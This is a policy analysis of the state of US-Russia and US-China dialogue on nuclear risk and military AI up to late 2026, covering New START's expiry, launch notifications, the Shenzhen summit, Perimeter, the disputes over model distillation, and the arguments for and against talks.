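American and Russian officials still seem to warn each other of missile launches, and Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026. But the two governments have no regular talks about nuclear weapons, and AI appears to have come up between their leaders only in passing. The closest they came to a forum for discussing AI was a strategic stability dialogue that began in July 2021 and had ended by February 2022.

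### The dialogue of 2021

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold the Strategic Stability Dialogue when they met in Geneva on June 16, 2021. They wanted it to prepare for whatever would replace New START and to find ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, and Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, led the delegations, which first met in July. In September the delegations set up two working groups, one on the principles and objectives of future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects".

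The second group was the natural place to discuss new technology. Its title presumably covered anything, nuclear or not, that could disable a country's nuclear forces or weaken its retaliation, including missile defenses, cyberattacks on command systems, and software that helps find mobile missiles. The word "actions" also makes software easier to include, because officials can discuss how a military uses it even though inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles. But the statement announcing the groups did not mention AI, and it is unclear whether either delegation planned to raise it.

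The third meeting, on January 10, 2022, dealt mainly with Russia's demands that NATO stop expanding and pull back its forces. The United States broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Neither working group published any results.

A smaller channel between White House and Kremlin officials closed at about the same time. They had been discussing ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of one of the best-known gangs. Russian officials said Washington ended the talks after the invasion. The talks would have been a reasonable place to discuss criminals who use AI models for hacking, and nothing comparable seems to have replaced them.

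### How New START ended

New START took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged data on their forces every six months. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which Biden and Putin used in 2021.

Verification stopped well before the treaty ended. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. The United States then stopped sending Russia most of its own data. In the last full data exchange, from September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States declared 1,420.

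In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, if the United States did the same and did nothing to upset the balance. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments never turned it into an agreement. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to AP's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Trump called for a better treaty instead. Later that month, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

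SIPRI estimates that both countries had more than 1,550 deployed warheads in January 2026, but this is not evidence of a breach. New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it could carry, and the American figure also includes shorter-range bombs in Europe, which the treaty did not cover. But each government would now have to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's promise.

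This also matters for AI because analysts increasingly use software to search satellite images for unusual activity at missile bases. The software needs reliable information about normal activity, and inspections and declarations provided some of it. Without them, analysts have fewer ways to discover that a program has misclassified routine maintenance as preparation to launch.

### What still works

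The most useful surviving arrangement is probably a 1988 agreement that requires each country to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. A 1989 agreement requires notice of one major strategic exercise a year. Neither agreement depends on New START, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending launch notices. Neither government seems to have withdrawn since.

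About half an hour before Russia first fired the Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, in November 2024, it warned the United States through the same risk reduction centers. The 1988 agreement didn't require the warning, because it doesn't cover missiles with a range as short as the Oreshnik's. Russia meant the launch as a threat to Western governments, but it also wanted to be sure they didn't mistake it for a nuclear attack.

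The two militaries have kept some contact too. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. The two defense ministers spoke by telephone the next day. A month earlier, China had refused a call from the same American defense secretary about its balloon. On February 5, 2026, the day New START expired, US European Command announced that the United States and Russia had agreed to restore high-level military dialogue during talks in Abu Dhabi about the war in Ukraine. There is little public information on how often officers have used this channel. The stated purpose of the dialogue was to support peace efforts, and the announcement did not mention AI.

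| Contact | Condition in late 2026 | Any known discussion of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of missile launches and major exercises | Apparently still in use | No |
| Direct line between the leaders | Apparently still in place | No |
| High-level military dialogue | Restored by agreement in February 2026, with little known about its use | No |
| Meetings between presidents | Resumed in November 2026 | Yes, by Putin's account |
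| Strategic Stability Dialogue | Ended in 2022 | None published |
| New START inspections and data | Ended | No |

Trump has also relied on personal envoys, especially Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, in talks about Ukraine. Unlike most diplomats, they have access to Putin, but neither is a nuclear specialist.

Ryabkov, who led the Russian side in 2021, has repeatedly explained in 2026 why the larger dialogue has not resumed. In June he said Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing some aspects of strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. But he wanted the United States to change its policy toward Russia first. RIA Novosti reported in August that Russia was open to dialogue, and Lenta.ru reported in September that he thought its resumption depended on Washington. In October he said the conditions for it were not in place. These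 statements are consistent if Russia wants talks but expects American concessions in return, perhaps over Ukraine or sanctions.

### The three presidents in Shenzhen

The meeting on November 19 was the first between the leaders of the United States, China and Russia. Putin credited Xi with the idea. According to *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026), Trump's stated goal was "denuclearization", and his push for cuts surprised many observers. Trump had already suggested a three-way cap on warheads after visiting Beijing in May.

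The result was a declaration of four short points. The leaders supported reform of the UN, planned to produce more refined petroleum, and criticized the International Criminal Court. The fourth point, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought, and promised a dialogue "on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The White House published the same declaration, so, unusually, there is a common text. It does not set a date for the dialogue, list participants, or mention AI.

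Putin gave a fuller account at his press conference, where he said the three leaders had talked about the opportunities and threats AI created. Everyone had broadly agreed, he said, that they should pay attention to certain uses of AI to prevent threats to security, according to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. He did not say which uses. This is the clearest sign that a Russian and an American president have discussed the risks of AI, but it depends mainly on Putin's word. Prime, a Russian business news agency, reported that he told a Russian AI conference a week later that the wider APEC summit had paid particular attention to cooperation on using AI, including in social services, which is a much easier subject than AI in missile warning.

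China may have raised the matter. Alexei Maslov, who heads Moscow State University's institute for Asia and Africa, predicted before the summit that AI would very likely come up because China was talking about it constantly. He told Vesti that Chinese rules aimed to have people, not AI alone, make the main security decisions. Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed about military operations also fits this explanation. If China did raise it, Putin may have been agreeing with a general remark by Xi rather than proposing anything to Trump.

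Trump and Putin also held a separate meeting, their first since Alaska in August 2025, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). There seem to be no reports that they discussed AI there.

Most outside observers were cautious about the summit. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, points to the lack of a timetable for negotiations. Michael Froman, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin’s First Trilateral* (2026), thinks appearances mattered more than substance and asks whether the three-way format will last. Putin said that only God knew what would happen next, though he hoped the talks would continue, in this format or another.

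Ryabkov was more discouraging the next day. Kommersant quotes him as saying there were no grounds to say that Russia would begin a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well. This seems to contradict what Putin had just signed, though Ryabkov may have been distinguishing arms control, which limits weapons, from a looser conversation about reducing risks. He allowed that the three-way talks could bring a detailed discussion closer. He also thought it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing, a position that leaves room to discuss AI along with anything else Russia objects to.

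### What Russia says about military AI

Russia accepts human control of autonomous weapons in principle but resists attempts to define it. In the Geneva talks on these weapons, its delegates have argued for years that existing international humanitarian law covers them and that a new treaty is unnecessary. They agree that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but want each government to choose how to maintain human control, for example by limiting a weapon's targets, its area or the time it can operate, or by letting an operator switch it off. They have objected to the phrase "meaningful human control", which many other countries want in a treaty, because they think it is vague and politicizes the discussion.

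The Russian defense ministry has a policy on AI in weapons, which Russia has presented in Geneva. It calls for human responsibility and reliable systems, but lets the ministry decide whether a system meets these standards. Many armed forces would prefer this arrangement. Its weakness is that outsiders cannot tell a carefully supervised weapon from one whose operator merely turned it on.

The Geneva talks work by consensus, so Russia alone can slow them down. In March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, it blocked the formal opening of a session, complaining about travel restrictions on its delegates. The others had to meet informally. Russia also has a military reason to avoid binding rules. Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and have responded with software that can follow a target after the link is lost. A rule requiring a pilot to approve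 each strike would prohibit some of the most useful drones on the battlefield.

The United States voted with Russia on this subject at the UN in 2025, so the two governments agree on more than their relations suggest. Their common ground is mostly a wish to keep their freedom of action. That is a poor basis for rules, but it could be enough for a private exchange about how each side tests its weapons.

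Russia's most authoritative public document on nuclear weapons is the doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024. It reserves the decision to use them for the president and lists conditions that could lead to their use, including "reliable" information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. The 2024 version added reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that then cross the Russian border. The doctrine does not mention AI, but software could matter most in deciding whether information is reliable, and a large drone attack is harder to classify than a few hundred missiles coming over the Arctic. A president could keep sole authority and still depend on a program to determine whether the drones were part of a strategic attack.

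Unlike the United States, Britain, France and China, Russia does not appear to have made a public promise of human control over nuclear decisions that mentions AI. It would rather the nuclear states discussed the subject among themselves, and the five recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty could do so at the meetings they already hold from time to time on doctrine and risk. Russia's refusal may therefore reflect its dislike of being told to make the promise, and there is no public evidence that it plans to automate the decision.

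### Perimeter

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is the usual example of a machine that could start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that an American submarine-launched missile could destroy Moscow before they decided whether to retaliate, so they wanted a way to pass on a launch order even if they were dead and ordinary communications had failed.

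Outsiders know about its design largely from people who worked on it, especially Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed several of them. By these accounts, the General Staff would first have to switch the system on during a crisis. A network of sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground. If the sensors found them, the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it could not, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

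People are therefore involved at both the start and the end of the process. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a version with no officers in the bunker and that the leadership rejected it. But the officers would know little more than that the sensors had reported explosions and that Moscow was silent, and they might have only minutes to decide. Their decision would still count as human control under the narrowest reading of the term.

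Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning and could wait to see whether any missiles landed. Waiting is the best protection against a false alarm, but Perimeter only helps if leaders trust it and actually wait. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so the threat of certain retaliation could not deter an American attack.

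The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Its current condition is not public, and there is no evidence that it uses machine learning. The version Yarynich described did not need it, since fixed rules can combine a few sensor readings. If Russia has replaced those rules with a trained program, how the program handles damaged sensors would matter a great deal, because a nuclear war would produce readings unlike those it was trained on.

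Russian politicians still use the system as a threat. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, told Trump in an online argument to remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. The next day Trump said he was moving two submarines closer to Russia. Neither seems to have prepared for war, but a government may want its rival to believe that its response would be automatic. Russia may therefore not want to explain that several officers must approve the launch, because that would make the threat less frightening.

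A newer problem is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered uncrewed underwater vehicle meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. In October 2025 Putin announced a successful test. A president would presumably order its launch, as with a missile. But a missile arrives within about half an hour, while Poseidon could travel for days, mostly out of reach of radio. Its software would have to avoid obstacles and find the target, and it is not known whether Russia could recall it if the war ended during the trip. The Lima formula of human control over the decision does not settle such a case, because the facts behind the decision could change before the weapon arrived.

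### Could AI restart the talks?

AI has some advantages as a first subject. The two governments could discuss it without agreeing on missile limits, resuming inspections, or asking the Senate to approve a treaty. A joint promise that a human will decide on nuclear use would not require either government to change its policy, since both already leave that decision to the president. Officials could then compare general practices, such as keeping sensor systems separate or training crews to question a computer's output, without revealing where the sensors are. The launch notices show that practical arrangements can survive very bad relations.

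In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, offered Russia talks on nuclear risks and on what should follow New START, without waiting for the war in Ukraine to end. In the same speech he suggested that the five recognized nuclear states discuss keeping a human in the loop for nuclear command. Russia rejected the offer of talks. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in January 2024 that there was no basis for them while the West was, in his view, waging a hybrid war against Russia. Russia had apparently decided that Washington valued its participation, and it did not want to take part without getting something in return.

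Trump's better relations with Putin might make talks more likely. He rejected new sanctions on Russia in 2026, according to AP, and calls Putin a friend. But Ryabkov's statements since June suggest that the Russian foreign ministry still wants a broader change first.

Talks on AI would also be hard to separate from the war for technical reasons. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radars, which Russia needs to detect an American missile attack. If a Russian officer were asked how his country confirms a warning, he would first want to know whether the United States had helped with the targeting. He might also say that the damage to the radar network has increased Russia's need for software to interpret the remaining data.

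Missile defense is similar. Trump plans a large defensive system, called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. Russia fears that the United States could strike first and then use its defenses to stop the few missiles that survived. Golden Dome would have to track many objects at once and choose which to attack within minutes, so it would depend heavily on automation. The sensors and software that warn of an attack would also guide the interceptors. American officials would find it hard to ask about the software in Russian radars while declining to discuss their own.

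Limits on warheads would come up as well. If better software helps the United States find mobile launchers, Russia has a reason to keep more warheads so that enough survive. It would then want to treat software and warheads as parts of one balance, as it wanted to do with missile defense in 2021.

Those who think AI can be separated from other US-Russia disputes and those who think it cannot are probably talking about different things. A statement that only a human may order nuclear use could stand on its own, and the two presidents could agree on it in minutes. But it would do little about false warnings, since neither country is known to be planning an automatic launch. Discussing how software produces and filters warnings would be far more useful, but it would lead straight to Ukraine and missile defense. The main reason to begin with the statement is that officials would have to meet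 again to work out what it meant. US and Chinese officials have not done so in public in the two years since Lima.

### How this differs from the US-China case

| | United States and Russia | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of arms control | More than 50 years of negotiated limits, with inspections from the late 1980s | No treaty limiting each other's weapons |
| Notice of missile launches | Standing agreement since 1988 | No standing agreement |
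| Presidents' meetings in 2026, by late November | One known | Three |
| Official dialogue on AI | None known | Established in September 2026 |
| Joint statement on human control of nuclear use | None known | Lima, November 2024 |
| Most advanced civilian AI | American models only | Both countries |

Experience with arms control helps mainly with the slow work of agreeing on definitions and notices. American and Russian specialists have argued for decades about what counts as a deployed warhead or a launcher, and they have standard forms for notifying each other of planned actions. They could probably agree on the wording of a notice about an uncrewed nuclear vehicle faster than American and Chinese officials could. But many of the people who carried out inspections have retired or moved to other work since 2020, and nobody is training replacements on real visits. If the pause in inspections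 lasts much longer, the two countries will still have the documents, but few people will remember how the process worked.

The United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to follow up because of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2026 American and Chinese officials met quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. So China talks to the United States regularly about trade and civilian AI but rarely about nuclear weapons.

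China's smaller arsenal will also complicate any three-way talks. Trump said before the summit that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return for a halt to their own buildup. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still nearly three times as many as China. *Trump invokes Yalta talks* (Abdalla, 2026) reports that Trump said this would be hard for him to do and that he cast further doubt on American cuts after the summit. Talks about AI in warning systems would avoid this problem, because a false alarm endangers all three countries whatever the size of their arsenals.

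Russia has much less to offer on civilian models, although Putin claimed in Shenzhen, according to RT, that it had a global advantage in AI. An American company is unlikely to need warning about an accident at Sber's laboratory. But Russian criminals and intelligence officers can use other countries' models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download, so an American hospital might have as much to fear from Russia as from China. That threat calls for talks like those on ransomware in 2021, rather than an exchange about how laboratories test their models.

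Russia is also building closer ties with China on AI. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026) reports that when Putin visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi criticized American nuclear policy and promised to cooperate on AI, among many other subjects. Russia and China have had an agreement to notify each other of missile launches since 2009. If the dialogue promised in Shenzhen begins, the gap in that system of warnings will be between the United States and China.

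## What stands in the way of dialogue?

China has broken off several kinds of official talks with the United States since 2022, usually over Taiwan rather than anything said in the talks. Diplomats call it linkage when one side makes talks on one subject depend on another. Linkage is the obstacle that has most clearly stopped officials from meeting. Other obstacles, such as the rivalry over chips and the absence of the right experts, have mostly affected what officials could discuss once they met.

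### Taiwan and linkage

*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures that China announced in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, three days after she landed there in August 2022. China canceled talks with the United States between regional military commanders, on defense policy and on military safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants.

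The military channels, which would be the most useful contacts after a collision at sea, took longest to come back. Climate talks resumed after about three months, but the two defense ministries did not hold their policy talks again until January 2024, and the regional commanders did not speak until that September.

Trade talks were not on the list. The new AI dialogue takes place within the trade consultations, so a Taiwan crisis may be less likely to interrupt it than if it were part of the military talks. Discussions of AI in weapons would not have this protection, because military officers would have to take part.

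China used linkage again on July 17, 2024, when foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would "hold off" on a new round of nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages, worth about $1 billion in all, that the US government had announced since the previous round in November 2023. Lin said talks could continue only if Washington respected China's "core interests". The State Department replied that the decision undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports that American officials also accused China of following Russia's lead in refusing such talks.

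Arms sales to Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, argues that Lin's full explanation and the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks suggest other motives. Later events partly support him. In October 2024 the United States approved another arms package for Taiwan, worth about $2 billion, and three weeks later Xi and Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If arms sales ruled out any discussion of nuclear weapons, Xi would not have agreed to this. It seems more likely that China chooses which talks to give up, and most readily gives up those it values least.

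Washington has also put off or ended talks because of other disputes. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of a Chinese balloon over the United States, and the United States ended its strategic stability dialogue with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

Preventing an accidental war is in everyone's interest, so no government should use talks about it as a bargaining chip. But this argument against linkage won't persuade a government that regards its attendance as a favor to the other side. It would be more practical to rely less on attendance. American and Russian missile notices have outlasted almost all meetings between the two countries because sending them is a standing duty that doesn't require anyone to meet. The United States and China could similarly agree to keep sending AI warnings even when their dialogue is suspended.

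So far China has not linked AI talks to Taiwan, but Xi has raised both subjects in the same meeting. According to *APEC live* (2026), a running account by Nikkei Asia reporters in Shenzhen, he asked Trump for more coordination on AI risks and urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "major setbacks" in relations.

### Chips and copied models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American officials say this is meant to keep powerful computing away from the Chinese military, while Chinese officials see it as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy. The two governments therefore have trouble discussing AI safety without also discussing who may buy the chips.

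The September 2026 talks between the US and China in New York excluded export controls on AI chips and on the equipment for making them, according to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Stanciuc points out that these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Excluding them let the two sides discuss AI incidents without either having to give way on chips. But China got nothing on the subject it cared about most, and it may see less reason to be forthcoming on the subjects Washington chose.

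A newer dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains another model on the best answers. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but American companies restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

On September 8, 2026, twelve days before the New York talks, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, since at least late 2024. They often used resellers called "transfer stations", which get around the American companies' regional restrictions and make users hard to trace.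 The agencies said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government ordered it.

In July, after Washington threatened sanctions over the alleged copying, China's commerce ministry said it was "understood" that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). China also promised to protect its legal rights, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). In September, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning called the agencies' charges unfounded and credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance", ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. In the same reply, the ministry called for closer cooperation on AI.

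Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended it as a standard technique but said they were open to acting when it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

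There is good evidence that Chinese developers widely distill American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. They described this openly in a paper, which suggests they saw nothing shameful in it. The evidence about the Chinese government's role is weaker. Reuters found official documents that encourage distillation, but none that direct companies to distill American models. An American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

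The dispute affects safety talks because an American official who explains how a company tests its models may seem to be handing over more of the same know-how. Another difficulty is that the agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter" the answers they give suspected copiers, so that the copiers gain less from them. A Chinese model trained on such answers might be unreliable in ways its developers don't expect. If it later caused an accident, Chinese officials could blame the United States, and American officials might not know whether the accusation was true.

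The transfer stations could still be a shared concern. A reseller that hides a Chinese developer from an American company can also hide a criminal, and both governments say they want to keep criminals from misusing powerful models. The two sides could discuss how to identify the customers behind these resellers without settling whether distillation is theft.

### Being ahead and being behind

China refuses to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. The Korea Times notes that China has consistently rejected a three-way treaty since Trump's first term. In Beijing's view, equal cuts would preserve the American advantage, and a freeze would make it permanent.

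China asks instead for a no-first-use pledge, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It has made this promise since its first nuclear test in 1964, and in 2024 it proposed that the five recognized nuclear states make the same promise to each other. China gives up relatively little by making the pledge, because it has the smaller arsenal and would gain less by striking first. The United States would give up more, because its allies in Europe and Asia rely partly on the threat that it might use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack. American officials also doubt that China would keep its promise in a losing war. The two governments lack the trust to believe such a pledge. If they had it, false alarms would be less dangerous, because an officer who saw a single alert would have more reason to doubt it.

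The United States worries about giving up its lead in AI, while China worries about rules that would keep it behind. In New York in June, Bessent repeated his May claim that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead". *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he considered a Chinese lead a bigger risk than safety or job losses. In September he said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models. That is hard to reconcile with calling a Chinese lead the biggest risk, though he was probably trying to motivate one audience and reassure the other.

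His explanation may be partly right. A country that is behind has more to learn from an exchange about testing, and Chinese officials may have become more interested after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos could do. But being behind has made China less willing to join nuclear talks, so an American lead can't be enough to bring it to the table. The difference is probably that Washington has wanted limits on nuclear weapons, which would lock in China's disadvantage, but only an exchange of information on AI. If the United States proposed limits on training the largest models while it was ahead, China would have the same reason to refuse as it has with warheads.

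The early Cold War supports the view that inequality between rivals is a good reason to leave limits out of their first talks, but not to avoid talking. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, a ratio of about seven to one. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline despite being far behind, but agreed to limit its missiles only in 1972, when it had largely caught up. The United States has a similar advantage over China today, about six to one in usable warheads.

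### Who attends, and what they may say

The people who know a system best are often absent from the talks. All four named participants in New York, including China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, are economic officials. Stanciuc reports that lower-level teams continued the next day, but it is unclear whether they included anyone who tests AI models. No officer responsible for nuclear warning systems is known to have attended either the New York meeting or the 2024 meeting in Geneva.

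The absence of company researchers is a particular problem for the United States, whose government does not own the leading models. Nikkei reported before the New York talks that American officials planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. But a laboratory may refuse. In 2026 Anthropic declined to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. The refusal was a sensible precaution, but it shows that American negotiators cannot promise what a company will share. Chinese officials have more power over their companies, but they know less about the technology than the companies' engineers do.

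Even when the right people meet, secrecy may keep them from talking freely. During the first Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic weapons, which began in 1969, General Nikolai Ogarkov reportedly took an American delegate aside and asked that the Americans not discuss the details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet diplomats, who were not supposed to know them. The talks survived because Moscow had sent officers like Ogarkov as well as diplomats, and because the Americans had learned many of the facts about Soviet missiles from their own satellites and could supply them. Satellites can't gather such facts about software, so secrecy is a bigger obstacle to talks about AI.

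Secrecy still leaves some topics open to discussion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust might get in the way. For example, officials could say whether two people must confirm an order to a weapon, without naming the weapon. Each government could also tell its specialists in writing what they may not discuss.

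Differences in terminology cause less trouble than secrecy, but they can hide a real disagreement. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese proposal for AI *anquan* could cover a model that malfunctions, a hacker who steals it, or a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party. An interpreter has to choose one English word, and the American side may then believe it has agreed to something narrower than the Chinese side meant. A shared glossary could solve this, but not the dispute over distillation, because both sides know what that word means and disagree about whether the practice is theft.

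The published agendas also differ. China's public summary did not list testing before release or human judgment, the two subjects Bessent had named. The difference may only mean that Chinese officials publish less.

### Politics at home

Official talks often lapse when a government changes. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi created a regular dialogue on cybercrime, which met three times before Obama left office. Trump's first administration replaced it with another that met once, in October 2017, and then lapsed. Biden's AI dialogue with China also lapsed after a single round in Geneva.

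The present dialogue depends heavily on Trump and Xi. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor could easily drop a dialogue that voters associate with him, particularly since no law requires it. The best protection is probably to give the work to career officials early. They can keep using an agreed form or a duty telephone after an election, with much less publicity than a summit attracts.

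Congress could be an obstacle sooner. The Republicans lost control of it in November 2026, and Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment". In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China, and later budgets have kept a version of the rule for NASA, with exceptions. A similar rule for CAISI, the office that tests AI models for the US government, would keep some of the best-qualified Americans out of the dialogue.

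Such a rule does not look likely yet, since opinion on AI talks does not follow party lines. When Semafor asked three senators about the talks in May, James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration. Of the two Democrats, Andy Kim, a former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details, and Richard Blumenthal was opposed.

Domestic politics also affects which subjects leaders choose. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides may prefer to start with something easy, such as farm trade, where they can show results. He thought a farm deal would also help Trump after his party's losses in agricultural states. A successful AI dialogue gives leaders nothing to show, because its best result is that a crisis does not happen.

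China has its own domestic constraints, which are harder to observe. Mao Ning's remark about self-reliance suggests one. The Chinese leadership presents the country's AI industry as a national achievement, so its negotiators could hardly admit in a published text that the industry owes much to American models. They might accept a rule against copying if it applied equally to both countries.

### The case against talking

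Critics of the talks fear above all that China will use them to steal intellectual property. Blumenthal told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve such theft and that he was not sure China was a "trustworthy partner". The copying dispute gives this fear some support, and so does research with military uses. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents that found researchers linked to the PLA had used answers from American models to train defense systems. A critic could reasonably conclude that anything American experts reveal about safety will also reach the Chinese military.

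The 2015 cyber agreement between the US and China may have helped for a while, but it did not last. Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the following year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018, a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was well outside the agreement's terms.

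But this evidence does not show that talks cause theft. The PLA-linked researchers needed only answers from American models, and they got them without any dialogue between governments, so refusing to talk would not have stopped them. The added risk is that talks could reveal information no customer can get, such as an unpublished test for biological weapons knowledge or a description of how a laboratory protects its models. American officials can decide not to share this information. The objection is therefore a good argument for preparing carefully, with technical advisers who can recognize risky questions that sound harmless.

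Another worry is that China could keep talking while it catches up, and that American officials might put off unwelcome measures to avoid spoiling the next meeting. A person familiar with the trade talks complained to Axios in July 2026 that the United States had raised its concerns repeatedly and "provided China time to reverse course", while China kept escalating. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* also reports that Trump was hesitant to press Xi over documents alleging Chinese meddling in the 2020 election. These are signs that leaders soften their complaints before a summit.

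On the other hand, the administration announced plans that same week to ban Chinese robots and power inverters, and it tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If China hoped that talking would delay American controls, it has had little success so far. The AI dialogue also does not require the United States to stop anything. The worry would be more serious if the two sides negotiated a pause in AI development, because a country that secretly ignored it would gain an advantage every month, and it is unclear how the other could check.

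The third complaint is that talks are propaganda. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) thinks the three presidents' Shenzhen declaration mostly flatters its signatories and protects them from accountability. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Reuters that Putin had gained credibility and escaped "pariah status", while Trump got a photo opportunity he did not need. They have a point about the summit, which gave Putin an immediate benefit in return for a promise of future dialogue. The criticism applies much less to working meetings. The public did not learn about the Chengdu discussion until four months later, so neither government could have used it for show.

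Supporters answer that talks are also a way to learn about a rival. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going". She wanted to know how China was developing AI and where it was succeeding and failing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that other former officials also saw national security benefits even in dialogue for its own sake.

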